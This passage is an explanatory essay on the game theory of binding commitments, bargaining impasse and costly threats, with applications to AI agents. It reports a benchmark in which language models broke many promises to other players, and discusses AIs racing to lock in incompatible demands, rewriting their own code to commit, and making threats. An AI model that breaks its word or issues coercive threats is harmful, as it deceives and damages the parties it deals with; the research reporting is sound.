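A fair coin toss to decide who gives up would have an expected payoff of 5 for each player. If each program randomizes separately, sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up, so the best equal expected payoff is only 3.125.

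The players can create a shared coin toss without a mediator. Each secretly writes down 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope. If the numbers match, A gets the prize, and if they differ, B gets it. As long as one player chooses at random, the other can't influence the odds. Players who communicate online could replace the envelopes with cryptography. Each represents their choice by publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and reveals the factors only after both numbers are public.

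Kalai and colleagues used a more general version of this lottery to prove that conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Their theorem has several conditions:

- Two players each have a finite number of possible actions, and both know all the payoffs.
- Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a lawyer or a program, that responds to the other player's device.
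- Every pair of devices leads to a definite action for each player, and the players cannot override it.
- Either player may decline to commit and simply play the original game.

The result also holds for more than two players if they can coordinate their punishments. It holds for players with private information if they can use DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices for conditional disclosure.

Such devices would solve all the commitment problems described above. In the two-period example, B could submit a program that gives A 100 points now and 60 later if A's program keeps the peace. The gunslingers could submit programs that hold fire against each other, and the loser of a lottery would have a program that accepts the result.

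But B's program must still control B after B has become stronger, which is when B would most like to replace it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that program-based commitments have problems when others can't inspect all the code or when someone can change it afterward. A government that could break a treaty could presumably also switch off the program that enforced it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code.

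Analyzing another program is also harder than checking whether two files are identical. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored it. Later researchers designed programs that try to prove that their opponent will cooperate. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld looked for equilibria that don't depend on exact copies, and his solution was an early form of the simulation method that DiGiovanni and Clifton use. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, however, programs that rely on simulation can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

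The parties also have to choose the same agreement. Kalai and colleagues compare their model to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties are fairly likely to do this if they talk beforehand. But being able to commit can do harm, because parties can bind themselves to incompatible demands.

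### Contracts between language models

Better reasoning doesn't remove the need for commitment. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in games played only once. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do better by writing their own contracts.

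In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. A player must use a chip of the matching color to enter a square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and otherwise gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximize its own score.

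The experiment used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40, only the blue player needed help. Each of the six models played against a copy of itself.

In the main version, players couldn't exchange chips directly. They could only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they could break those promises. The researchers compared this with three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate before the first move:

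- **Coded contracts on squares** specified who would pay for which squares, and software made the payments automatically.
- **Coded contracts on points** transferred up to 20 points from a player who reached the goal to the other player.
- **Plain-language contracts** also covered squares, but another language model read the negotiation and judged whether each move fell under the agreement.

Coded contracts on squares raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The other two made little difference, at 78% for contracts on points and 75% for plain-language contracts. Most of the improvement came from three models:

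| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a coded contract on squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 52% | 82% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% |

The models with the lowest scores gained the most from contracts. Broken promises explain only part of this, since Llama 4 Scout broke more than half of its promises but gained nothing. Some broken promises may have been mistakes, because the count includes players who had run out of chips.

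When players could swap chips immediately, coded contracts on squares raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. The small gain fits the theory, because an immediate swap requires less trust than a promise to pay later.

Some boards also created a small shift in power. If both squares next to the goal were blue, for example, the red player needed help with its second-to-last move, while the blue player might no longer need anything in return. Without a contract, the player who controlled those squares broke 30% of its promises to help the other player onto them. Contracts on points gave that player a stake in the other's success, and the figure fell to 21%.

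On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with plain-language contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with coded contracts on squares. The plain-language contracts usually covered slightly fewer squares than needed, so players still had to make other arrangements during the game. They proposed about half as many of these as players with coded contracts did, and often gave the contract as their reason for not trading. Judging errors don't explain the poor results, since the judge made only 3 in 1,155 approved moves.

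On boards where only the blue player needed help, coded contracts on squares raised its average score by 68%, while the red player did not gain significantly. The models often agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares, although bargaining theory would predict that the red player would demand something for its help. They may not have worked out which squares would be worth most to them. GPT-4.1 bargained harder on these boards when the players could see each other's positions and chips. In contracts on points, the red player then negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

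The models were well behind the best of 2026, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each set of rules. Enforcement was also nearly perfect. Software transferred the chips or points, and a player who couldn't make a payment owed under a coded contract on squares immediately scored zero. No player could cancel a contract or become strong enough to ignore it, as B could in the two-period example.

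## How can binding commitments cause conflict?

Commitments help parties keep a deal, but a party can also use a commitment to hold out for a better deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer and that the seller would sell for $16,000 rather than lose the sale. If both sides know this, no price between those figures is an obvious stopping point, because each side knows that the other would concede a little more.

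Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, the seller's best option is to accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by making it worse for himself to pay more.

The seller can get around the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. The buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller couldn't bring them all into the negotiation.

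Real negotiators have less artificial ways to commit themselves. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, may persuade their members that only an incompetent leader would settle for less than $2. The leaders then can't accept less without losing their positions. Governments negotiate under laws that the legislature has no time to change, or make speeches that turn the public against any concession. A company can send an agent with a fixed price limit and no way to ask for new instructions.

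The same tactic works in the 100-point example, where a fight is worth 50 to A and 20 to B. If only A binds itself to accept no less than 75, B does better to take 25 than to fight. If only B binds itself to accept no less than 45, A does better to take 55. But if both make these commitments, their demands add up to 120, which is more than the 100 points available. They fight, even though neither has any secrets and both would have preferred any deal that gave A between 50 and 80.

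### When both sides commit

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins. If they bargain by letter, each is bound on signing a letter, but the other learns of it only when it arrives. Their letters can cross in the post, leaving both bound to incompatible offers and preventing a sale. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because they can't be deterred by learning of the other's commitment.

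Game theorists often illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves loses face. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Each driver's best choice is therefore the opposite of the other's, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where one choice is best whatever the other player does. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best choice is to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

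Bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 points, and each commits to a demand of 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. Each gets what it demanded if the demands fit within 100, and both get nothing if they don't. A's payoff comes first:

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

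In two equilibria, no value is wasted. A gets 60 and B gets 40 in one, and the split is reversed in the other. A prefers the first and B the second, and they can't tell from the rules which to expect.

In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses its demand at random. A demand of 40 always brings in 40. If the other agent demands 60 with probability *p*, a demand of 60 brings in 60(1 − *p*) on average. The two demands are equally good when *p* is one third, so if each agent demands 60 a third of the time, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. Both then demand 60 in one case in nine and get nothing, and each expects 40 points instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. Together they lose 20 points on average, about 11 from cases where both demand 60 and 9 from cases where both demand 40 and leave 20 points unclaimed.

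Making collisions more painful doesn't help here. If a collision also costs each agent *c* points, the equilibrium probability of demanding 60 falls to 20/(60 + *c*):

| Extra loss from a collision | Each demands 60 | Demands collide | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 3 | 1 time in 9 | 40 |
| 40 | 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 25 | 40 |
| 140 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | 40 |

Collisions become rarer, but each is worse, and the agents leave points unclaimed more often. The expected payoff stays at 40 because the cautious demand always earns 40.

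This result depends on the unclaimed points going to waste. If the agents shared them, each would demand 60 only a fifth of the time and expect 48 points. If each agent then lost an extra 50 points in every collision, the expected payoff would rise to 49. But Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyze a bargaining game in which making conflict more damaging sometimes makes it less likely and sometimes more likely.

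### When impasse is hard to avoid

Chicken has several equilibria, so it doesn't predict how often agents will clash. Research that began with Crawford (1982) gets sharper predictions by assuming that nobody knows in advance how binding a commitment will be.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes how the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible public demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither could be sure beforehand which side the public would support. Hazare drew so much support that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by giving way. The government had less to lose and backed down.

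In Dutta's version of Crawford's model, two agents announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each agent privately learns what it would lose by backing down. With probability *q*, the loss is greater than the whole prize, so the agent won't back down; otherwise, the loss is zero. Each agent then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both stick, they get nothing.

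Suppose the prize is 100 points and each agent has probability *q* = 0.2 of being stuck with its demand. In one equilibrium, each agent demands 60 and gives way unless it is stuck. If both give way, each gets the 40 the other offered and half of the remaining 20. Talks fail when both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time, and each agent expects 48 points. More generally, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 50 + 50*q* and talks fail with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.9, each demands 95, talks fail 81% of the time, and each expects only 9.5 points. Even so, neither agent gains by making a compatible demand, because the other's demand leaves it only 5.

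Dutta also proves that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. The reason is easiest to see if both agents' losses become public after they make their demands. Suppose A and B intend to split the prize evenly, *q* is 0.2, and A asks for 99 instead:

- A is stuck and B is free 16% of the time. B accepts 1 point, and A gains 49.
- Both are stuck 4% of the time, and A loses 50.
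- In all other cases, A can still fall back on 50.

A gains almost 6 points on average from the gamble, so the even split is not an equilibrium. At *q* = 0.9, A would lose about 36 points on average from the same gamble. Commitments that probably won't hold are therefore more tempting than ones that probably will, because they are less likely to leave both sides stuck.

In 2008, Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a starker result, in which both agents demand the whole prize. In their model, as Dutta describes it, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, and an agent whose attempt fails has to back down if the demands are incompatible. Suppose B claims all 100 points, attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the agents split the prize evenly if neither is committed. If A makes no attempt, it gets 50 points when B's attempt fails, for an average of 10. If A also claims 100, it gets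 all 100 points 16% of the time and 50 points 4% of the time, for an average of 18. So A also attempts to commit, and 64% of the time both attempts succeed and both agents get nothing.

According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashes may be unavoidable when agents can attempt commitments only before negotiations and can't be sure of success. If attempts always succeeded, A would get nothing whether or not it committed too, and B's commitment might deter it from doing so.

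Dutta objects that the chance of success should depend on the size of the demand. An agent offered 40 points has more reason to accept the embarrassment of backing down than an agent offered 1, so a greedy demand makes the other side more stubborn. In another version of the model, the loss from backing down can take any value in a range, and each agent observes it with a small error. If both agents face the same loss, only the one with the larger demand ever gives way. Each therefore wants to demand slightly less than the other, and there is no equilibrium with an impasse. If the losses are independent, there is also no impasse as long as large losses are likely enough. Whether commitment leads to impasse in these models thus depends on the losses from backing down, which are hard to observe in real negotiations.

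Agents who can bargain again after a failed attempt have further ways to end a conflict. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, agents know the cost of every concession and can make new demands after a failed round. They always agree eventually. In some equilibria, agreement is delayed while they soften extreme initial demands, but they agree at once if they never follow a plan when another would suit both better. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, assume instead that commitments lapse at random. The agents first commit to incompatible offers, then wait for one commitment to lapse. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms are.

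When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether binding commitments lead to waste. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* compares rules for groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some threshold. A wasteful equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, probably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

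### Racing to commit first

When the side that commits first gets the better outcome, each side has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead even very capable agents to commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices, not about how they came to face those choices. Such an agent gives in once it learns that the other side has committed, because giving in is then its best option. It also takes advantage of any agent that would give in to it. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other side has done.

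"Before" refers to the order in which agents learn things rather than clock time. An agent that works out what its rival will commit to is in the same position as one that has received a letter from the rival announcing the commitment. It may therefore do better to commit before thinking about its rival. Schelling's point about the advantage of being out of reach thus also applies to what an agent learns through its own reasoning.

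Agents are more likely to commit to incompatible demands when each rushes to commit first. Suppose A and B each commit to demanding 60 out of 100 at a random moment within an hour, unless they first learn that the other has committed. If that news takes six minutes to arrive, both commit 19% of the time. If each tries to be first by choosing a random moment within the first ten minutes, both commit 84% of the time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because checking the other's commitment takes time, both may do this before either finds out.

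One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure is to commit before thinking enough to see the danger. An agent also wants to learn more before it does anything drastic, but the race to commit first pushes it to stop learning too soon. This reply is sound, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is. An agent that expects its rivals to commit slowly, or to revise their commitments when they clash, has little reason to rush.

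Another objection is that people can make commitments too, yet destructive fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, whereas people can't simply choose to be resolute for life. He adds that AIs may find it easier to make their commitments credible and may be less restrained by concern for their reputations. These are conjectures about future systems, and an agent that can change its own code may also be able to undo the change.

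An agent can also refuse to reward whoever commits first. Suppose B will never accept less than 50, whatever A has done. If A can foresee this, A has no reason to rush to commit to 60. But if A has already committed, B's refusal leaves both with nothing. The refusal is itself a commitment, and it prevents conflict only if A learns of it before committing and the two agree on what counts as an unreasonable demand.

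A cooling-off period might also help. Agents would announce commitments that became binding only after a delay, so each could withdraw its own after seeing the others'. But all the agents would have to take part, and an agent that had secretly bound itself elsewhere could still take advantage of the others' freedom to withdraw.

Waiting to make commitments can also be harmful. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some good deals depend on both sides being uncertain about the future. The ecologists and welfarists who each had an even chance of winning their race could both gain from a compromise worth about 62 to each. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to offer that compromise. A rule against all early commitments would prevent such deals along with the harmful ones.

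Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and says he is not certain the problem is big. No one has observed a commitment race between AIs of the kind he describes. The case for taking it seriously is that such a race could happen even if neither agent is malicious or badly informed about the other's strength.

### Fair by different standards

Two sides that wanted only a fair deal might seem to have nothing to clash over, and there is some evidence for this. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 participants in Germany bargain in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. The proposer suggested a split, and the responder set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

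In one version, only the responder could make a binding commitment beforehand. Theory predicted that responders would demand 10 euros, but on average they committed to demanding slightly more than half the money. In the other version, both people could commit at the same time, and their demands clustered around 6 euros each. By the late rounds, pairs in both versions wasted almost nothing, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost money through rejected offers.

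The equal split was obvious to these pairs, but bargaining is harder when more than one standard of fairness is plausible. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other.

People who knew only their own prize almost always split the tickets evenly. When each person knew both prizes, they could also aim for equal expected winnings, which meant giving 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize. Agreements then averaged about halfway between these two divisions and varied much more. Across the experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it wasn't public who knew what.

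Roth explained the failures with a game like the one with demands of 60 and 40. Suppose the person with the $5 prize demands either 80 or 50 tickets, and the other demands either 50 or 20. In the mixed equilibrium, the person with the $5 prize demands 80 three-fifths of the time and the other demands 50 three-eighths of the time, so they fail to agree in 22.5% of cases. This rate is within the observed range, but a later, larger experiment showed that the model doesn't fully explain how the failure rate varies.

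The participants had motives besides fairness. When only the person with the $20 prize knew both prizes, that person usually refused to reveal the larger one, so the only standard the pair could use was an even split of the tickets. Many of their partners suspected they were being treated unfairly but accepted the split.

Even a small difference between sincerely held standards of fairness can cause a clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum possible gains. Suppose a compromise gives the welfarists *w* points and the ecologists 100 − *w*²/100, while failure to agree leaves both with nothing. The Nash solution gives the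 welfarists 57.7 and the ecologists 66.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 61.8. If the welfarists have committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the ecologists to the Nash solution, both get nothing, even though accepting the other's standard would have cost either side only about 4 or 5 points.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They were concerned with companies that train AI agents separately and then let them negotiate. For example, suppose two companies' agents have to choose the same plan, and both get nothing if they choose differently:

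| | A gets | B gets | Total | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Plan 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Coin toss between them | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 1,800 |

An agent that wants the largest total chooses plan 1. An agent that wants to help whoever gets less chooses plan 2, and an agent that maximizes the product tosses a coin. All these standards are impartial, because each would lead to the same choice if A and B swapped places. In a symmetric game, every impartial standard would lead to the same fair coin toss, so the difficulty arises only when the parties' positions differ.

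Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents, far less capable than today's language models, and then had agents from different pairs play each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, there was only one obvious way to cooperate, and agents that had not trained together typically cooperated.

Two other games had several reasonable ways to cooperate. In one, the agents repeatedly had to choose the same option but preferred different ones. In the other, they moved around a grid and could collect some coins only by reaching them together. Collecting those coins produced the largest total payoff but favored one agent. Agents that hadn't trained together did slightly worse than agents that had if they were trained on the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they were trained on different ones. In the coin game, some agents mistook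 a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard. Each agent starts with one standard from its own list and picks again at random if its partner seems to follow a different one. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the standards it recognizes. In the repeated choice game, these agents failed to cooperate only when their lists had no standard in common. Making just one agent adaptive also improved results significantly in both bargaining games.

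But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A's agent accepts either plan and B's agent accepts only plan 2, they always end up with plan 2. Suppose that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either plan. The companies then face this choice:

| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent insists on plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is flexible** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |
| **A's agent insists on plan 1** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

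This is another game of Chicken, because each company wants a rigid agent if the other's is flexible and a flexible one if the other's is rigid. Flexibility is better than certain failure, so companies that expect a clash have a reason to add to their agents' lists of acceptable standards. They also have a reason to make their agents favor the standard that suits the company, which makes failure more likely.

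The experiments assumed that each agent knew exactly what the other wanted, and the designers wrote the list of fairness standards by hand. Agents that had to infer each other's goals might find it harder to tell a different standard from a selfish one. DiGiovanni favors safe Pareto improvements, partly because they don't require the agents to agree on what is fair. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

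### Is the list of causes complete?

Fearon explains war mainly by private information and commitment problems, and Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes later research as having concentrated on the same two. Neither accounts for conflict between agents that have each bound themselves to demand 60 out of 100. These agents may have no private information, and they fight because they keep their commitments, whereas a commitment problem arises when agents can't credibly promise to keep an agreement.

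In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed a taxonomy that includes this case. It separates agents that cannot disclose information or make conditional commitments from agents that can but fight anyway. Fearon's explanations cover the first group. Agents in the second group can still make incompatible demands or have conflict-seeking preferences such as spite. This matters for AI because better tools for verification and commitment would address Fearon's causes without removing the others, and stronger commitments could make incompatible demands more dangerous.

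The argument that there are no other causes rests on DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem about conditional disclosure. If agents can prove the relevant facts and make their commitments depend on one another's, an efficient equilibrium exists. So if such agents still waste value, they must have failed to reach it.

This reasoning is valid, but the list is complete partly by definition. "They failed to reach the efficient equilibrium" describes crossed letters, hasty commitments, rival standards of fairness and bad luck in a mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't predict which of these will happen. Powell's complaint about theories based on bad equilibria also applies here, because we still have to explain why the agents ended up in one.

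The theorem also assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs. Suppose A and B share every fact, can make any commitment they like, have no desire for conflict and haven't bound themselves to anything. They could still disagree so much about who would win a fight that no deal satisfies both. If Harsanyi was right that such a disagreement is irrational, the taxonomy covers every conflict between two rational agents, but it still needs a separate entry for agents that draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

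## Why are costly threats made and carried out?

Besides committing to hold out for a larger share, an agent can make a threat, which is a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying it out would also harm the threatener. If the other party complies, the threatener gets what it wants and avoids that harm. Otherwise, the threatener has to do something that hurts both sides and no longer serves any purpose.

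### Threats, warnings and offers

Schelling distinguishes threats of this kind from warnings, which state what a party would do anyway. A shop that promises to match any price cut by its rival is giving a warning, because matching the cut would be its best response even if it had promised nothing. If the rival then leaves its prices alone, both shops gain. By contrast, a union that threatens a long strike over a few cents an hour would lose more by striking than the raise is worth, so it has no reason to strike even if the employer refuses. The employer will take the threat seriously only if the union has somehow committed itself to striking.

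A threat often works only if it comes with a promise. An extortionist has to convince the target both that refusing will bring harm and that paying will prevent it. A target who expects the harm either way has little reason to pay.

Threats and offers both make one party's action depend on another's. They differ in how the possible outcomes compare with the baseline, which is the target's situation without the proposal. Suppose B has 100 points. If A tells B to hand over 30 or lose 50, B will end up with 70 or 50, both worse than the baseline. If A offers to sell B something worth 50 points for 30, B will end up with 120 or 100, neither of which is worse.

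The baseline is not always obvious. Suppose A has been doing 50 points of damage to B's property every month and now proposes to stop for 30 a month. The proposal looks like an offer compared with last month, because B gains by accepting, but it is a threat compared with a world in which A leaves B alone. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer relative to what the slave expects, but a threat relative to the slave's right not to be beaten. Philosophers still disagree about which baseline to use.

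Forethought describes a threat as leaving the target thinking the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not the target gives in. This definition settles the case of the monthly damage, but it is less helpful when two parties claim the same thing. For example, if a state threatens to blockade its neighbor until the neighbor hands over an island, whether the state is extorting territory or recovering it depends on who originally owned the island.

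Deterrence raises the same difficulty as extortion, because both rely on threatening a harm that neither side wants. A deterrent threat aims to stop the target from doing something, so a target that complies keeps what it has, whereas extortion requires the target to give something up. But a party that disputes the baseline will see the other's deterrence as extortion.

### When a threat pays

Suppose A demands 30 points from B. Carrying out the threat would cost A 5 points and B 50. If B yields with probability *q*, A's expected gain is

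30*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 35*q* − 5

This is positive whenever *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%.

| Chance that B yields | A's expected gain | B's expected loss | Expected destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.5 | 48 | 49.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 46 | 44 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 26.5 | 32 | 5.5 |

At a 20% chance of success, A makes the threat because it gains 2 points on average. The expected destruction is 44 points, and nearly all of that loss falls on B.

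A's condition doesn't include the harm to B. A would be just as willing to threaten 500 points of damage if inflicting it also lost A 5 points, and B might then be more likely to yield. Schelling observes that a deterrent threat can't be too large, except that the target may find it too awful to believe. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so the threatener has little reason to keep it in proportion.

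B loses 30 points if it complies, and 50 if it refuses and A follows through. If B cares only about its own payoff, it should therefore comply when it thinks A is more than 60% likely to follow through, so the threat can work even if B isn't certain that A will act. The economist Daniel Ellsberg analyzed blackmail in terms of this threshold, often called the critical risk, in a 1959 lecture.

If A remained free to choose after a refusal, it would do nothing and keep its 5 points. A target that knew this would never give in. The threat therefore works only if A commits to it beforehand, and that commitment forces A to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

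### Why threats are carried out

A would not make the threat if it knew that B would refuse, and B would normally comply if it knew that A was bound to act, so there must be some other explanation for why threats are ever carried out.

Agents may make and carry out threats because they can't tell which targets will yield. Suppose A can threaten 100 targets and knows that 20 of them will yield, but not which ones. If it threatens them all and commits to carrying out the threat against any that refuse, it gains 600 points from the 20 that yield and loses 400 carrying out the other 80 threats. A comes out 200 points ahead, while the threats destroy 4,400 points. A judged the odds correctly and still benefits, because others bear most of the damage from its failed threats.

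Targets can also fail to show in time that they won't yield. According to Schelling, a target that is genuinely obstinate, or can't understand the threat, may be the most convincing of all, and so may never be threatened. But if the threatener commits itself before noticing that the target won't yield, both sides lose.

Once a threat has failed, both parties would like to cancel it. Schelling points out that they may still be unable to, because each way of cancelling it leads to a different outcome. A, who made the threat, might want B to make a small concession first, while B wants A to back down publicly. A also had reason to remove in advance every excuse for backing down, because B would have taken any visible loophole as a sign that A was not serious.

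A may also commit to punishing an act at about the same time as B commits to performing it, before either learns of the other's commitment. Schelling adds that parties who recognize this danger may hesitate to commit.

Reputation can give a threatener a selfish reason to carry out a threat even when it is free to stop. In the example, each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance that a later target yields is worth 3.5 points to A. If carrying out one threat has that effect on two later targets, A gains 7 points and loses 5. B loses 50 points, which from A's point of view serves as a warning to others. Schelling notes that car insurance companies can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because they will have to settle many more accidents.

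Some people carry out threats because they are angry. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, study a form of anger in which people who end up with less than they expected become willing to give up money to punish whoever is responsible. They suggest that a promise raises the other person's expectations, which makes costly punishment more likely if the promise is broken. The prospect of that punishment could make people more willing to trust and cooperate. On this account, being willing to do harm for no gain can be useful if others know about it and act accordingly.

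### Threats in the laboratory

*Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested whether people do better when they can threaten each other. Pairs of women played the owners of two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each trip paid 60 cents, minus 1 cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both trucks included a one-lane stretch, so if they met there, one had to back up. A longer route avoided that stretch, but a player who took it lost 10 cents on the trip.

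The players could do well by taking turns. One would lose a few cents by waiting, while a standoff of a minute used up the whole payment for a trip. Deutsch and Krauss then gave some players a gate that they could close to keep the other's truck off the narrow road:

| Who had a gate | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither player | Pairs soon learned to share the road, and both players made a profit on average |
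| Acme only | Both players did worse than without gates, and Bolt lost more than Acme |
| Both players | Standoffs began immediately, and pairs lost the most money |

Acme would have earned more without a gate. Bolt did worse when both had gates than when only Acme did, so being able to retaliate didn't protect it. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same pattern in a two-person bargaining game. Players had the most trouble agreeing when both could threaten, somewhat less when only one could, and maximized their payoffs only when neither could.

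Threats may not always reduce joint earnings. In many cases, players learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on. In another experiment, which used a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, pairs who could send threats earned more than pairs who could send only promises, and pairs who could send neither earned the least. A threat to punish cheating can help two people cooperate, as it does in repeated games.

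Closing the gate also differs from carrying out a threat in Schelling's sense, which only makes things worse for the person who does it. Acme could gain an immediate advantage by closing the gate, forcing Bolt to back up, then opening it again and driving through. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of giving people a weapon than about how they respond to a costly commitment.

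Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, came closer to the theoretical case. They had 742 people in the United States bargain online in pairs over 100 tokens. There were 11 rounds, each with a new partner and a minute to agree. If a pair failed to agree, each person received a payoff that both had known in advance. In some versions, one of them could then use a "nuclear option" that left the other with nothing and the user with only 9 tokens. By not using it, that person would have kept at least 30.

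Nobody could gain money by using the option, and nobody could build a reputation with it because the victims didn't find out until the end of the experiment. Even so, 15% of the people who had the option used it at least once. They used it in fewer than 3% of all encounters, and were more likely to use it when a failed negotiation left them with little and their partner with a lot.

Heinicke and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of impulse and spite. In their model, a spiteful person puts some weight on their share of the total and the rest on their own payoff. If failing to agree would leave the person who can destroy the tokens with 30 and their partner with 60, the formula implies that this person prefers destruction when the weight on the share is above about 0.52. If the payoffs are reversed, the weight must be above about 0.82. People may also press the button in the heat of the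 moment, which in the model is less likely the more they would lose.

The option did much more damage than its rare use suggests. On a scale where 0% is the worse of agreeing and not agreeing and 100% is the better, pairs achieved 84% without the option and 57% with it. Total payoffs fell by more than 3%. Part of the loss came from people who triggered the option, and part from people who accepted bad deals to avoid it. The option made wasteful deals more common. In one situation, each person would have received 60 tokens without a deal, so any division of the 100 tokens wasted 20.

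The people who held the option did not generally earn more, but their partners earned less. In a version where holders had to activate the option openly before using it, participants expected them to use it more often, but they used it about as often. Activating it helped against partners who were bargaining especially hard. The stakes were small and the pairs were strangers, so we can't use these results to estimate how often governments or AI agents would carry out threats. They do show that a threat can reduce earnings even when almost nobody carries it out.

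### Refusing to give in

If threats benefit the threatener only when targets yield often enough, a target could try to prevent them by never yielding. In the example with a demand of 30, a threatener that knows B will always refuse expects to lose 5 points by threatening, so it does not threaten B. B then loses nothing, while a target known to give in would lose 30 points each time.

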